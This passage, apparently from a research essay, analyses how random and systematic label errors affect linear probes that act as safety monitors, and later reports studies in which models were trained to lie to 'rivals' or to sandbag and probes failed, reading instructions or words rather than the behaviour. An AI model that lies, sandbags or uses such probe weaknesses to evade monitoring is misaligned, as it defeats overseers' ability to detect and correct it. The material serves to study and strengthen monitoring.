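In their example, 10% of the data is positive, the classes are two standard deviations apart, and 30% of the labels are flipped at random. The best possible classifier is wrong on 7.0% of examples, and their formula gives a limiting error of 8.6% for LDA trained on the flipped labels. Although LDA's error is only slightly higher and its AUROC is unchanged, it catches only 16% of the positives, compared with 46% for the best classifier.

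The flip rates are equal here, so the probability of a positive recorded label crosses one half where the true probability does. LDA misplaces the boundary only because it makes a wrong assumption about the shape of the recorded classes. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a text by a vote among the most similar training examples, make no assumption about shape. Cannings and colleagues show that their error rate still approaches the best achievable rate when flip rates are equal.

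### Why logistic regression shrinks, and when it turns

Suppose the logistic model is right for the true labels, so that $\eta(x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$. After random flips, the probability that the recorded label is positive is $r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,\sigma(w^\top x+b)$. This curve levels off at $r_0$ on one side and at $1-r_1$ on the other, while a logistic curve with nonzero weights always levels off at 0 and 1. No choice of weights makes the two curves match, so the logistic model is misspecified for the recorded labels, and more data won't fix that.

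The weights shrink because the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a group of texts are each harmful with probability 0.999, but one label in ten is wrong. A probe that predicts 0.999 for these texts has an average loss of about 0.70 on them, slightly worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 0.5. Lowering the prediction to 0.9, which means lowering the score from 6.9 to 2.2, cuts the loss to 0.33. The effect is milder near the boundary. With equal flips at rate $r$, the log-odds of the recorded label change $1-2r$ times as fast there as those of the true label, which is 0.8 times as fast at 10% noise. The fitted weights are a compromise between the shrinkage that suits each region.

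If all weights shrink in the same proportion, the probe's ranking of examples does not change. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) gives conditions under which the weights keep their proportions. It considers an outcome that depends on $x$ only through one weighted sum $w^\top x$, and a regression that assumes the wrong curve for that dependence. Random flips create this situation. The main condition is that, for any other weighted sum $v^\top x$, the average of $v^\top x$ among examples with the same $w^\top x$ is a linear function of $w^\top x$. If this holds, and the loss is convex and has a proper minimum, the regression finds $w$ up to a constant factor.

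*Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification* (Park and Weisberg, 1995) gives a short version of the proof, which is easy to follow for a probe. Take any candidate weights $v$, and split the score $v^\top x$ into its average among texts with the same $w^\top x$ and a remainder. Random flips ignore the content of the text, so once $w^\top x$ is known, the remainder carries no information about the recorded label. With a convex loss, removing this remainder therefore never raises the average loss. If the condition holds, the average that is left is a multiple of $w^\top x$ plus a constant, which a linear probe can compute. So no weights give a lower average loss than the best multiple of $w$.

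In principle, the constant factor could be zero or negative, and a negative factor would reverse the ranking. Chang, Park and Yan (2025) point out in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* that Li and Duan did not rule this out, and they prove that the factor is positive under similar conditions. For random flips, their argument requires both flip rates to be below one half, so that the recorded probability crosses one half somewhere.

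The condition holds for Gaussian inputs and, more generally, for any distribution with elliptical contours. It also holds if each true class is Gaussian and both share a covariance matrix, as LDA assumes. But Chang and colleagues call the condition restrictive, and activations could violate it. Suppose one entry responds to program code, which is common in moderately suspicious texts but rare in harmless and blatantly harmful ones. With correct labels and a correct logistic model, this entry gets no weight if it does not affect the probability of harm. With flipped labels, the best logistic curve gives too low a probability of a harmful label for moderately suspicious texts and too high a probability for blatantly harmful ones. Giving code a positive weight partly corrects this misfit, so code raises the probe's score even though the label errors had nothing to do with code.

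Park and Weisberg simulated a violation of the condition with two inputs drawn from a skewed distribution. When the true weights were 1 and −1, the fitted direction was off by 26 degrees on average. When both weights were 1, the condition held for the same inputs and the fit was about as good as with Gaussian inputs. The same inputs can therefore give an accurate direction for one concept and a wrong one for another. The size of the error doesn't carry over to label noise, though, because the simulation fitted a straight line to a quadratic relationship, which is a much worse mismatch than fitting a logistic curve to one flattened by label noise. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, bound the error in direction for ordinary least squares when the condition fails. Long and Servedio constructed a much worse case for convex losses, in which even rare random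 label flips ruin the classifier.

These results are for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, but developers usually fit probes with one. A very strong penalty keeps all weights close to zero, where the gradient of the loss is proportional to the mean difference between the recorded classes. The fitted direction then approaches that of the mean-difference probe, a direction that random errors can't change. A moderate penalty gives a direction between this and the unpenalized one. The penalty also has more influence when the labels are noisy, because errors weaken the signal that moves the weights away from zero.

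A simulation in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) shows how much a misplaced threshold alone can reduce accuracy. It used 500 training examples with ten inputs, all given the same true weight. Ordinary logistic regression trained on clean labels was 96.6% accurate on correctly labelled test data. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the negative training labels lowered accuracy to 93.5%, 87.5% and 80.4%. With 30% of the negatives flipped, also flipping 10% of the positives raised accuracy to 84.2%.

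Li and Duan's condition holds in this simulation because the ten inputs have the same distribution and the same weight. With plenty of data, the direction should therefore be right and only the threshold wrong. One can check this by keeping the true direction and calculating where the best-fitting logistic curve crosses one half. The predicted accuracy is about 80% when only negatives are flipped and about 84% when both classes are, very close to what Tibshirani measured. Accuracy is higher in the second case because flipping some positives moves the threshold back towards its correct value. The developer could recover nearly all of the lost accuracy by resetting the threshold on correctly labelled data.

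### The cost in examples

With limited data, the shorter mean difference has a price even when the direction is right on average. Suppose the classes are equally common and both flip rates equal $r$. Then $a$ and $b$ also equal $r$, and the difference between the class means shrinks to $1-2r$ times its length. The scatter of the activations does not shrink with it, so random variation in the training sample turns the estimated direction more easily. Using $k$ times as many examples reduces that variation by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. To get back to the accuracy that clean labels would have given, a developer needs

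$$k=\frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}$$

times as many examples. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Moderate random noise is therefore cheap to offset if labels are easy to get, while noise close to one half is ruinous.

In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) study a close relative of the mean-difference probe. This classifier's direction is the sum of the activations of recorded positives minus the sum for recorded negatives, divided by the number of examples. They prove that, when a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, the number of examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $d/(1-2r)^2$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. They also prove that no method of learning from the same noisy labels can improve on this dependence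 on $d$ and $r$ in their setting. Cannings and colleagues find that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, flipping labels at the same rate in both classes multiplies the part of the excess error that comes from random variation by the same factor, $1/(1-2r)^2$.

The factor applies to a probe that averages out the label errors. A probe with many weights and few training examples can instead fit individual wrong labels, which harms the probe more than the factor implies.

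### A rare behaviour

Monitors often look for behaviour that is rare in the data. If 1% of 100,000 training texts are harmful, and a labeller flips 2% of the negatives and misses 10% of the positives, then 1,980 of the 2,880 recorded positives (69%) are wrong, although only about 2% of all labels are. The mean difference shrinks to $1-0.6875-0.0010$, or about 0.31, of its length with correct labels.

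False positives lower the factor much more than misses do. Halving the miss rate to 5% raises the factor only from 0.31 to 0.32, while halving the share of flipped negatives to 1% raises it to 0.48. A developer who can check only some of the labels should therefore check the recorded positives, which are also fewer than the recorded negatives.

If both classes scatter equally, the developer needs about 3.6 times as many examples to offset the label errors. The factor of 0.31 alone would require about ten times as many (1/0.31²), but the mean of the recorded positives now averages over 2,880 texts instead of 1,000, which makes it more stable.

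Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, and their means lie four standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. With enough data, the probe learns the right direction and its AUROC is 0.998, with or without the label errors. The table shows how well two common rules for placing the threshold work.

| Rule for the threshold | Labels | Recall | False-positive rate |
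|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the class means | correct | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Halfway between the class means | with errors | 99.96% | 26.5% |
| LDA's own intercept | correct | 80% | 0.08% |
| LDA's own intercept | with errors | 59% | 0.01% |

The same wrong labels move the two thresholds in opposite directions. The halfway threshold moves towards the negatives because most texts labelled positive are actually negative, and the monitor flags more than a quarter of harmless texts. The LDA threshold rises because the labelled classes overlap heavily, as they would if the behaviour were hard to detect, and the monitor misses two in five positives.

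The developer can avoid both problems by ignoring these rules and choosing the threshold that flags 1% of a sample of texts known to be harmless. Recall is then 95% in either case, because the probe's direction is correct in both. The sample needs correct labels, but it can be far smaller than the training set, and the developer does not have to find more examples of the rare behaviour.

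## How a probe with many dimensions and few examples fits wrong labels

Random label errors barely affect a probe's direction when there is enough data to average them out, but many probes are trained on far less. The last-token probe that Wu and Wei trained on a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights, and five of the ten training-set sizes they tried have fewer examples than that. A probe with fewer training examples than weights can reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones.

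To make a probe give $n$ texts any chosen scores $z_1,\dots,z_n$, a developer has to solve $n$ equations $w^\top x_i=z_i$ in $d$ unknown weights. A solution always exists if $n$ is at most $d$ and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. The developer can then choose a positive score for every text labeled positive and a negative score for every text labeled negative, so the probe fits every label even if the activations contain no information about the labels. Even with twice as many examples as weights, some boundary fits all the labels about half of the time if the labels are coin flips and the activations have no special alignment.

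Suppose a probe has three weights and two training texts, with activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Both texts are harmful, which shows in the first entry, but the second is labeled "harmless". The smallest weights that give the texts scores of 1 (harmful) and −1 (harmless) are (0, 1, −1). They fit both labels using only the entries that differ between the two texts, and the entry that signals harm gets zero weight. A new harmful text with activation (3, 0, 0.5) then scores −0.5, so the monitor misses it.

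Logistic regression without a penalty moves toward weights that fit every label, if such weights exist. Making those weights larger always brings the loss closer to zero, so the loss has no minimum. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) starts from an earlier result that, under gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that score every example labeled positive at 1 or more and every example labeled negative at −1 or less, including examples whose labels are wrong.

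### What the weight penalty does

With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the loss does have a minimum. Setting its gradient to zero gives

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a positive label that the fitted probe gives to example $i$. Each example pulls the weights along its own activation, with a force equal to the gap between its recorded label and the probe's prediction.

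If the penalty is weak, the scores can grow large, and correctly labelled examples then have almost no pull. A harmful text with a score of 4 gets a probability of 0.982, so its pull is 0.018 if its label is right and 0.982 in the other direction, about 55 times as strong, if its label is wrong. A few wrong labels can therefore outweigh many right ones. A strong penalty keeps all scores near zero and all probabilities near one half (if the classes are equally common), so every example has about the same pull and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones because there are more of them.

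Stronger regularization moves the probe closer to the mean-difference probe, so it loses logistic regression's adjustment for how the entries vary together, which can help when labels are clean and data is plentiful. The best regularization strength therefore depends on how noisy the labels are, and developers usually find it by trial. Wu and Wei tried eight strengths from $10^{-4}$ to $10^3$.

### Flipped labels in 113 datasets

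In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest available test of label noise in language-model probes. They collected 113 datasets with two classes each. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting the phrase "living room". A few resemble a safety monitor's work, such as detecting toxic messages and hate speech.

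The probes use the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which have 3,584 entries. Without added noise, the researchers trained on at most 1,024 examples per dataset, so the probes had more than three weights per example. Even so, logistic regression with a weight penalty had an AUROC of 1.000 for "living room" and 0.990 for whether a historical figure was American, though only 0.695 on true-or-false questions about common sense. A probe with fewer examples than weights can still work well when the labels are mostly right and the concept is easy to read from the activations.

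For the noise experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0 to 50%, and left the test labels unchanged. They had in mind a researcher whose data comes from users, some of whom answer at random. Such a user is right half the time, so flipping 20% of the labels corresponds to 40% of users answering at random. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the task.

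The researchers wanted to know whether features from a sparse autoencoder would make probes more robust. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features seem to match recognisable concepts. The noise experiment used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. For each dataset, they kept the 128 features whose averages differed most between the two recorded classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. This probe has 128 weights instead of 3,584, so it is much less able to fit wrong labels.

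Averaged over the datasets, the probe on autoencoder features was not meaningfully better than ordinary logistic regression at any noise level, although it did better on many individual datasets. It seemed to do worse as the noise increased. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave the same overall result. One possible reason is that wrong labels also affect which 128 features the method keeps. Another is that the penalty in ordinary logistic regression, which the researchers selected from ten values, already gave some protection against wrong labels.

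The experiment is less informative about how much the noise harms the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues graph AUROC at each noise level but don't print the values, and their discussion is about the gap between the two methods. Some labels are wrong even at the zero noise level, since they found many errors in one of the datasets, on grammar. They measured only AUROC, so the experiment can't show whether flipping labels moved the threshold.

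### Choosing a method with corrupted validation data

In their experiments on standard conditions, small training sets and unbalanced classes, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several kinds of probe, picked the one with the highest AUROC on held-out examples, and reported its AUROC on the test set. They dropped this selection step for label noise because the held-out labels were corrupted too. They thought a practitioner would rather use whatever had worked best elsewhere than choose arbitrarily based on corrupted labels. They therefore compared ordinary logistic regression directly with one autoencoder probe.

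Corrupted validation data can in principle still identify the better method, because random flips shrink every method's expected AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, which preserves their order. But a small validation set makes the comparison unreliable. With 40% of labels flipped in balanced classes, two methods with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 have expected scores of 0.58 and 0.57. Holding out a fifth of 1,024 examples leaves 205 for validation, and an AUROC measured on so few has a standard error of about 0.04. The errors partly cancel because both methods are scored on the same examples, but the choice would still be close to random. It would be much more reliable with tens of thousands of held-out examples, or with 5% noise.

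The same difficulty affects the choice of penalty strength. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it by validation AUROC, so in the noise experiment they presumably chose it with corrupted labels. A few hundred correct labels could be more useful for choosing the penalty strength than for training the probe.

### What a weak penalty does to image features

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured how much the penalty matters, using image classifiers rather than language models. They froze three networks trained on ImageNet photographs and trained linear probes on the networks' features to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, such as "ship" or "frog". They trained the probes on 5,000 images, after replacing 20% or 40% of the labels with a random wrong class.

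With correct labels, the probe on EfficientNet-B0 classified 88.8% of test images correctly. With 40% of the labels wrong, its accuracy fell to 49.0%. Accuracy on the other two networks fell from 82.6% to 64.0% for ResNet-18 and from 80.7% to 60.4% for VGG-16. The EfficientNet-B0 probe did have a penalty, but it was the default setting of a standard software library, which in the notation used here is $\lambda=1/n$, or 0.0002 for 5,000 images.

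Wang and Zhang used principal component analysis to find which directions in the features the probes were using to fit the wrong labels. This method ranks directions by how much the features vary along them, without using the labels. EfficientNet-B0 has 1,280 such directions. A probe restricted to about the first 60 reached 85.0% with the same noisy labels. With correct labels, using all the directions worked best, so the other 1,220 or so were harmful only because of the noise.

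The measured spectra suggest why. In all three networks, the first 40 directions contained about 99% of the separation between the class averages, so the remaining directions mainly gave the probe room to fit wrong labels. Part of the benefit of keeping only the leading directions comes from having fewer dimensions. For EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise, restricting the probe to randomly chosen directions raised accuracy by 27 points, compared with 36 for the leading ones.

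Reducing the number of directions was still not the best remedy. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 images with correct labels and used them to choose either the number of directions or the strength of the penalty. The table gives test accuracy after training on the other 4,000 images, some of which had wrong labels.

| Network | Wrong labels | Default penalty | Fewer directions | Tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
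| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1% | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

The tuned penalty on all directions performed best every time, beating even a combination of both remedies by 0.6 to 2.7 points. This makes sense because a penalty works like a gradual version of the cut. A direction with little variance needs a large weight to change the score, so the penalty suppresses it more than one with high variance. The probe can still use the low-variance direction if the evidence is strong enough.

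The mechanism should also apply to language models, since a linear probe works the same way whatever network produced its inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried probes that used fewer directions, though without label noise. Of their five types of probe, penalised logistic regression on all the directions most often had the highest AUROC.

Wang and Zhang's numbers may not carry over to safety probes. At 40% noise in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 60% of ships are labeled "ship", as are about 4% of the images in each other class. With two classes, those figures would be 60% and 40%, a much weaker signal. Judged by the difference between the two percentages, 40% noise in CIFAR-10 is about as severe as flipping 22% of the labels in a monitor's training data. Wang and Zhang also had four to ten examples per feature dimension, while safety probes often have fewer than one. The gain also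 depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, restricting the directions didn't help at 20% noise and added only 1.7 points at 40%.

A developer who copies the method also needs the 1,000 correct labels. Wang and Zhang don't compare their tuned probes with one trained directly on those correctly labeled images, so it isn't clear how much the 4,000 images with noisy labels added.

### When fitting every wrong label is harmless

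A classifier can fit every wrong label and still predict well, which theorists call benign overfitting. Chatterji and Long proved that this can happen with the maximum-margin classifier, which has no regularization penalty.

In a simplified model, the two classes have mean activations $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each text adds its own random variation, with variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. The probe adds up the activations of the training texts labelled positive and subtracts those of the texts labelled negative. When it scores a mislabelled training text, that text's own activation contributes about $d$ towards the wrong label. The class signal from all $n$ training texts contributes about $(1-2r)\,n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ towards the right label, where $r$ is the flip rate. If $d$ is larger, the probe reproduces the wrong label.

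A new text's activation is not in the sum, so its score is the same class signal plus random overlap with the training texts of about $\sqrt{nd}$, which is usually much smaller than $d$. Suppose there are 1,000 training texts, 100,000 dimensions, a flip rate of 10% and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=50$, which puts the class means about 14 standard deviations apart. A mislabelled training text's own activation then contributes 100,000 towards the wrong label, while the class signal contributes 40,000 towards the right one. The probe therefore memorises the wrong label, but does so along a direction that new texts barely overlap with. For a new text, the signal is 40,000 and the random part is typically around 11,000, so the probe is right more than 99.9% of the time.

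The maximum-margin classifier is more complicated, but Chatterji and Long show that it behaves similarly in very high dimensions. No training example's loss can exceed another's by more than a constant factor, so wrong labels can't dominate as they do with a weak penalty in fewer dimensions. Their theorem says that the share of new examples on the wrong side of the boundary, judged by true labels, is at most

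$$\exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}{d}\right)$$

for some constant $c$, with high probability. They also describe independent work from 2020 in which Muthukumar and colleagues studied inputs drawn from a single Gaussian. With enough dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier there is identical to the least-squares solution that fits all labels exactly, and it can classify well even when its numerical predictions are poor.

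Chatterji and Long's theorem has demanding conditions. The number of dimensions must be at least a constant times the larger of $n^2\log n$ and $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The classes must be equally common and far enough apart, and the share of wrong labels must be below a small constant. The variation within each class must be spread over many dimensions.

A typical probe has far too few dimensions to meet the first condition. Even if the constant were 1, 3,584 dimensions would allow only 32 training examples, and 1,000 examples would require about 7 million dimensions. The condition on the spread of variance is also doubtful. In Wang and Zhang's image features, 60 of EfficientNet-B0's 1,280 directions held 58.6% of the variance. If language-model activations are similarly concentrated, a probe has far fewer useful directions for fitting wrong labels than the number of entries suggests. Rescaling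 each entry to the same variance, as Wu and Wei do, wouldn't fix this, because the entries can still be correlated.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Chatterji and Long simulated 100 training examples with 5% of labels flipped and between 100 and 3,000 dimensions, well short of the theorem's requirements. The classifier fitted every training label in every run. As the number of dimensions grew beyond the number of examples, the test error fell at first, then rose again as more irrelevant dimensions were added. An unpenalised probe may therefore escape serious harm in practice, but a developer has no good reason to rely on this, because Wang and Zhang's results show that a nearly unpenalised probe can do very badly, and tuning a penalty takes very little effort.

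### The missing experiment on safety probes

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that deliberately flips labels in the training data of a safety probe. For now, one can only make a rough estimate. Wu and Wei fitted a formula for the error of a probe, defined as 1 − AUROC, when the probe reads every layer and token of a model with $N$ billion parameters and trains on $D$ labels:

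$$E=E_\infty+(0.5-E_\infty)\,\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}.$$

For true and false statements on Qwen2.5-7B, the error with unlimited labels, $E_\infty$, is about 0.095, and $B$ is about 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.14. If flipping 20% of labels at random has the same effect as dividing the number of examples by 2.8, the error rises to 0.20. With a million labels, the same flips would add less than 0.001 to the error.

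The first estimate is probably too optimistic, because this probe has 100,352 weights and only 10,000 training examples, so it can fit individual wrong labels. The formula's predictions also differ from the measured errors by about 0.03 on average. But the difference between the two cases is probably real, and it suggests that random label errors matter most for teams with small training sets.

Wu and Wei's data would also allow a test with naturally occurring errors. A second check of their dataset of harmful requests flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because a supposedly harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. They kept these pairs, arguing that a harmful request with one noun changed is still harmful. Retraining without the flagged pairs would show whether the doubtful labels affect the results.

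These doubtful labels cluster among mild requests, so they aren't random flips. That could matter a good deal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the language model BERT performed well despite artificial label noise but did much worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the text. The 2026 paper itself studies noise in retraining a whole model rather than a probe.

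## What a probe learns when the label errors are systematic

A judge that treats every mention of a pathogen as a warning sign will keep mislabelling microbiology homework however much data it labels. Random errors cancel out as a dataset grows because they aren't tied to any particular kind of text. The judge's errors all follow the same rule, so every new batch gives the probe more evidence for that rule.

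### A labeller who overreacts to vocabulary

This example uses two properties of a text: whether it is truly harmful, and whether it contains sensitive vocabulary such as the names of toxins. Each property has its own entry in the activation, which is 1 if the text has the property and −1 if it doesn't. The properties are independent and each holds for half of the texts, so the four combinations are equally common. The labeller marks 40% of the harmless texts that contain sensitive vocabulary as harmful, and makes no other mistakes. Harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary are a quarter of the data, so 10% of all labels are wrong.

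In (harm, vocabulary) coordinates, the recorded positives average (0.67, 0.17) and the recorded negatives average (−1, −0.25). The mean-difference vector is (1.67, 0.42), which is tilted 14 degrees towards vocabulary. If the labeller flipped a random 10% of all labels instead, the vector would be (1.6, 0), which is shorter than the correct (2, 0) but points in the same direction.

To see why more data doesn't help, write the recorded label as $\tilde y=y+e$, where $y$ is the true label and the error $e$ is 1 for a negative recorded as positive, −1 for a positive recorded as negative, and 0 for a correct label. The mean-difference vector is then

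$$\tilde\mu_+-\tilde\mu_-=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,x)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,x)}{\tilde\pi(1-\tilde\pi)} .$$

For random errors, the second covariance points opposite to the first, so it can only shorten the vector. In the example, the first covariance is (0.5, 0) and the second is (−0.1, 0.1). Their sum, (0.4, 0.1), has the 14-degree tilt. Neither covariance depends on the number of texts, so a larger sample only makes the estimate of the tilted direction more precise.

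A tilt of 14 degrees can matter at the low false-positive rates that monitors need. Suppose both entries also vary from text to text, with a Gaussian spread of 0.5, and the developer uses correctly labelled texts to choose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts. A probe trained on labels with random errors catches 95% of harmful texts. The tilted probe catches 88% (96% of those with sensitive vocabulary, but only 80% of those without it). It also flags harmless texts about 16 times as often when they contain sensitive vocabulary as when they don't. AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.993.

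If the labeller mislabels more than half of the harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary, the classifier that agrees best with the recorded labels flags every text that is harmful or contains sensitive vocabulary, instead of only the harmful ones. The table shows the effect on two probes when the entries are exactly 1 or −1. The logistic regression is fitted without a penalty and flags texts at a probability threshold of one half.

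| Harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary recorded as harmful | Wrong labels overall | Tilt of the mean difference | False-positive rate of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 14° | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 23° | 50% |
| 100% | 25% | 45° | 50% |

The mean difference tilts gradually, while the logistic regression changes abruptly. With enough data, the logistic regression reproduces the labeller's frequencies, so it gives a harmless text with sensitive vocabulary a 40% probability of being harmful in the first row and 60% in the second. In the second row, a developer could still fix the monitor by raising the threshold, because truly harmful texts get probabilities close to 1. In the third row, no threshold can separate harmless texts with sensitive vocabulary from harmful texts without it, because the labeller labelled both kinds the same way and both probes therefore give them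 the same score.

### Which errors a linear probe can copy

A probe can only copy the parts of the labeller's rule that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can express. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into an exact formula for linear classifiers that minimise squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the true probability that a text with activation $x$ is positive, and let $e(x)$ be the labeller's average error on such texts. Let $P$ stand for the operation that replaces a function with the closest one a linear probe can compute. With unlimited data and no penalty, the probe's mean squared error is

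$$\lVert f-Pf\rVert^2+\lVert Pe\rVert^2 .$$

The first term would remain even if every label were correct. The second is the part of the labeller's error that the probe inherits.

In the vocabulary example, the labeller's average error is 0.4 on one of the four kinds of text and zero on the others. With $h$ for the harm entry and $v$ for the vocabulary entry, this error equals $0.1\,(1-h+v-hv)$. A linear probe can compute the first three terms but not the product $hv$, so it reproduces three quarters of the labeller's squared error and removes the rest. Suppose instead that an annotator makes more mistakes late in the day, and the time of day is unrelated to the texts. Then nothing in the activations predicts the pattern, so the probe cannot learn it.

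This filtering probably gives safety probes little protection. Activations with thousands of entries represent topic, tone and vocabulary, and a careless labeller is likely to react to these same features. A probe can learn more of the labeller's rule when the activations represent more of the features behind it.

The most accurate labeller isn't always the best one to train on. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labellers have the same average squared error, 5, but the trained classifier's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ in whether the labellers' largest error lies in a direction that the classifier can represent. Comparing labellers with each other isn't enough to choose between them, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but don't reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai prove that the choice can require some correct labels, however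 much unlabelled data is available. Their exact results are for squared error, so they apply only loosely to logistic regression.

### Two concepts behind one set of labels

A probe can learn the wrong concept even if no label is wrong. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a language model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its system prompt. Someone who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

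Suppose a developer trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On those trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe for the prescribed answer would get identical labels and learn identical weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two concepts are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit, and the reversed ranking does not show that the model had learned to hide it.

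The second probe had about twice as many training examples. These included rival trials with correct labels, which a developer who has not yet caught a model lying would not have. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the system prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to compare two numbers to work out the bit. The probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading a result the model had computed. In a repeat of that experiment, a probe trained on ally trials fell to 0.374, although the model lied in only 55% of rival trials.

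The labels don't determine which of the two concepts a probe will follow. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were also trained with reinforcement learning, but in some runs they learned to give rivals the same answer every time. Probes trained on ally trials then had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. In a simpler version of the game, Jayabahu told Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals and trained two probes under different wordings of that instruction. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Validation data from the same source as the training data can't reveal this problem, because both concepts fit it equally well.

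The same ambiguity affects labels taken from an instruction to be honest or deceptive. If each instruction is equally common and the task gives the model a reason to lie, then the label "told to deceive" agrees with "the answer is false" at a rate of

$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of false answers under the two instructions. In Jayabahu's game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so the rate was 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of trials when told to be honest and in 68.8% when told to deceive, which gives 0.785. The remaining trials are the only ones that can show which concept a probe has learned. To expect 25 of them, a developer needs 100 trials at a rate of 0.75 but 2,500 at a rate of 0.99. An obedient model makes the instruction a more accurate label for lying, but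 it also makes it harder to check whether the probe detects lies or instructions.

In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that did not name any value for the bit, so nothing in them was false. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one with an AUROC between 0.989 and 1.000. On new games and new wordings of the instructions, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95. A probe can therefore do very well on this kind of dataset without detecting any lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained on inserted responses, but Jayabahu did not reproduce their datasets and does not claim that aliasing caused any published failure.

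Stricter labelling rules help with part of the problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This excludes honest mistakes and cases where the model ignored the instruction. But every lie under this rule follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe can catch all of them by detecting only the instruction.

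### Probes that read the words

Instructions are one example of text that gives a label away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers removed tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in the system prompt or in the model's written reasoning, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, probes for sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. Probes for bias had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test.

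These results don't depend on any label being wrong. If a system prompt tells a model to underperform, the words of the prompt may separate the two classes as well as the underperformance does, and they are probably easier to detect. The comparison with specially trained models is harder to interpret, because training has changed their activations and that change alone may make a probe do worse. Detecting the prompt's wording is legitimate for a monitor whose only task is to catch users who ask for bad behaviour, but it doesn't help against a model that misbehaves without being asked.

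He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes scoring a response as the model writes it raise false alarms when biological terms occur in harmless text, because a few high-scoring tokens can decide the outcome. They changed the training objective so that it compares the label of the exchange with the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. For harmless exchanges, the objective also penalises scores that vary a lot among the windows, with more weight on the suspicious windows.

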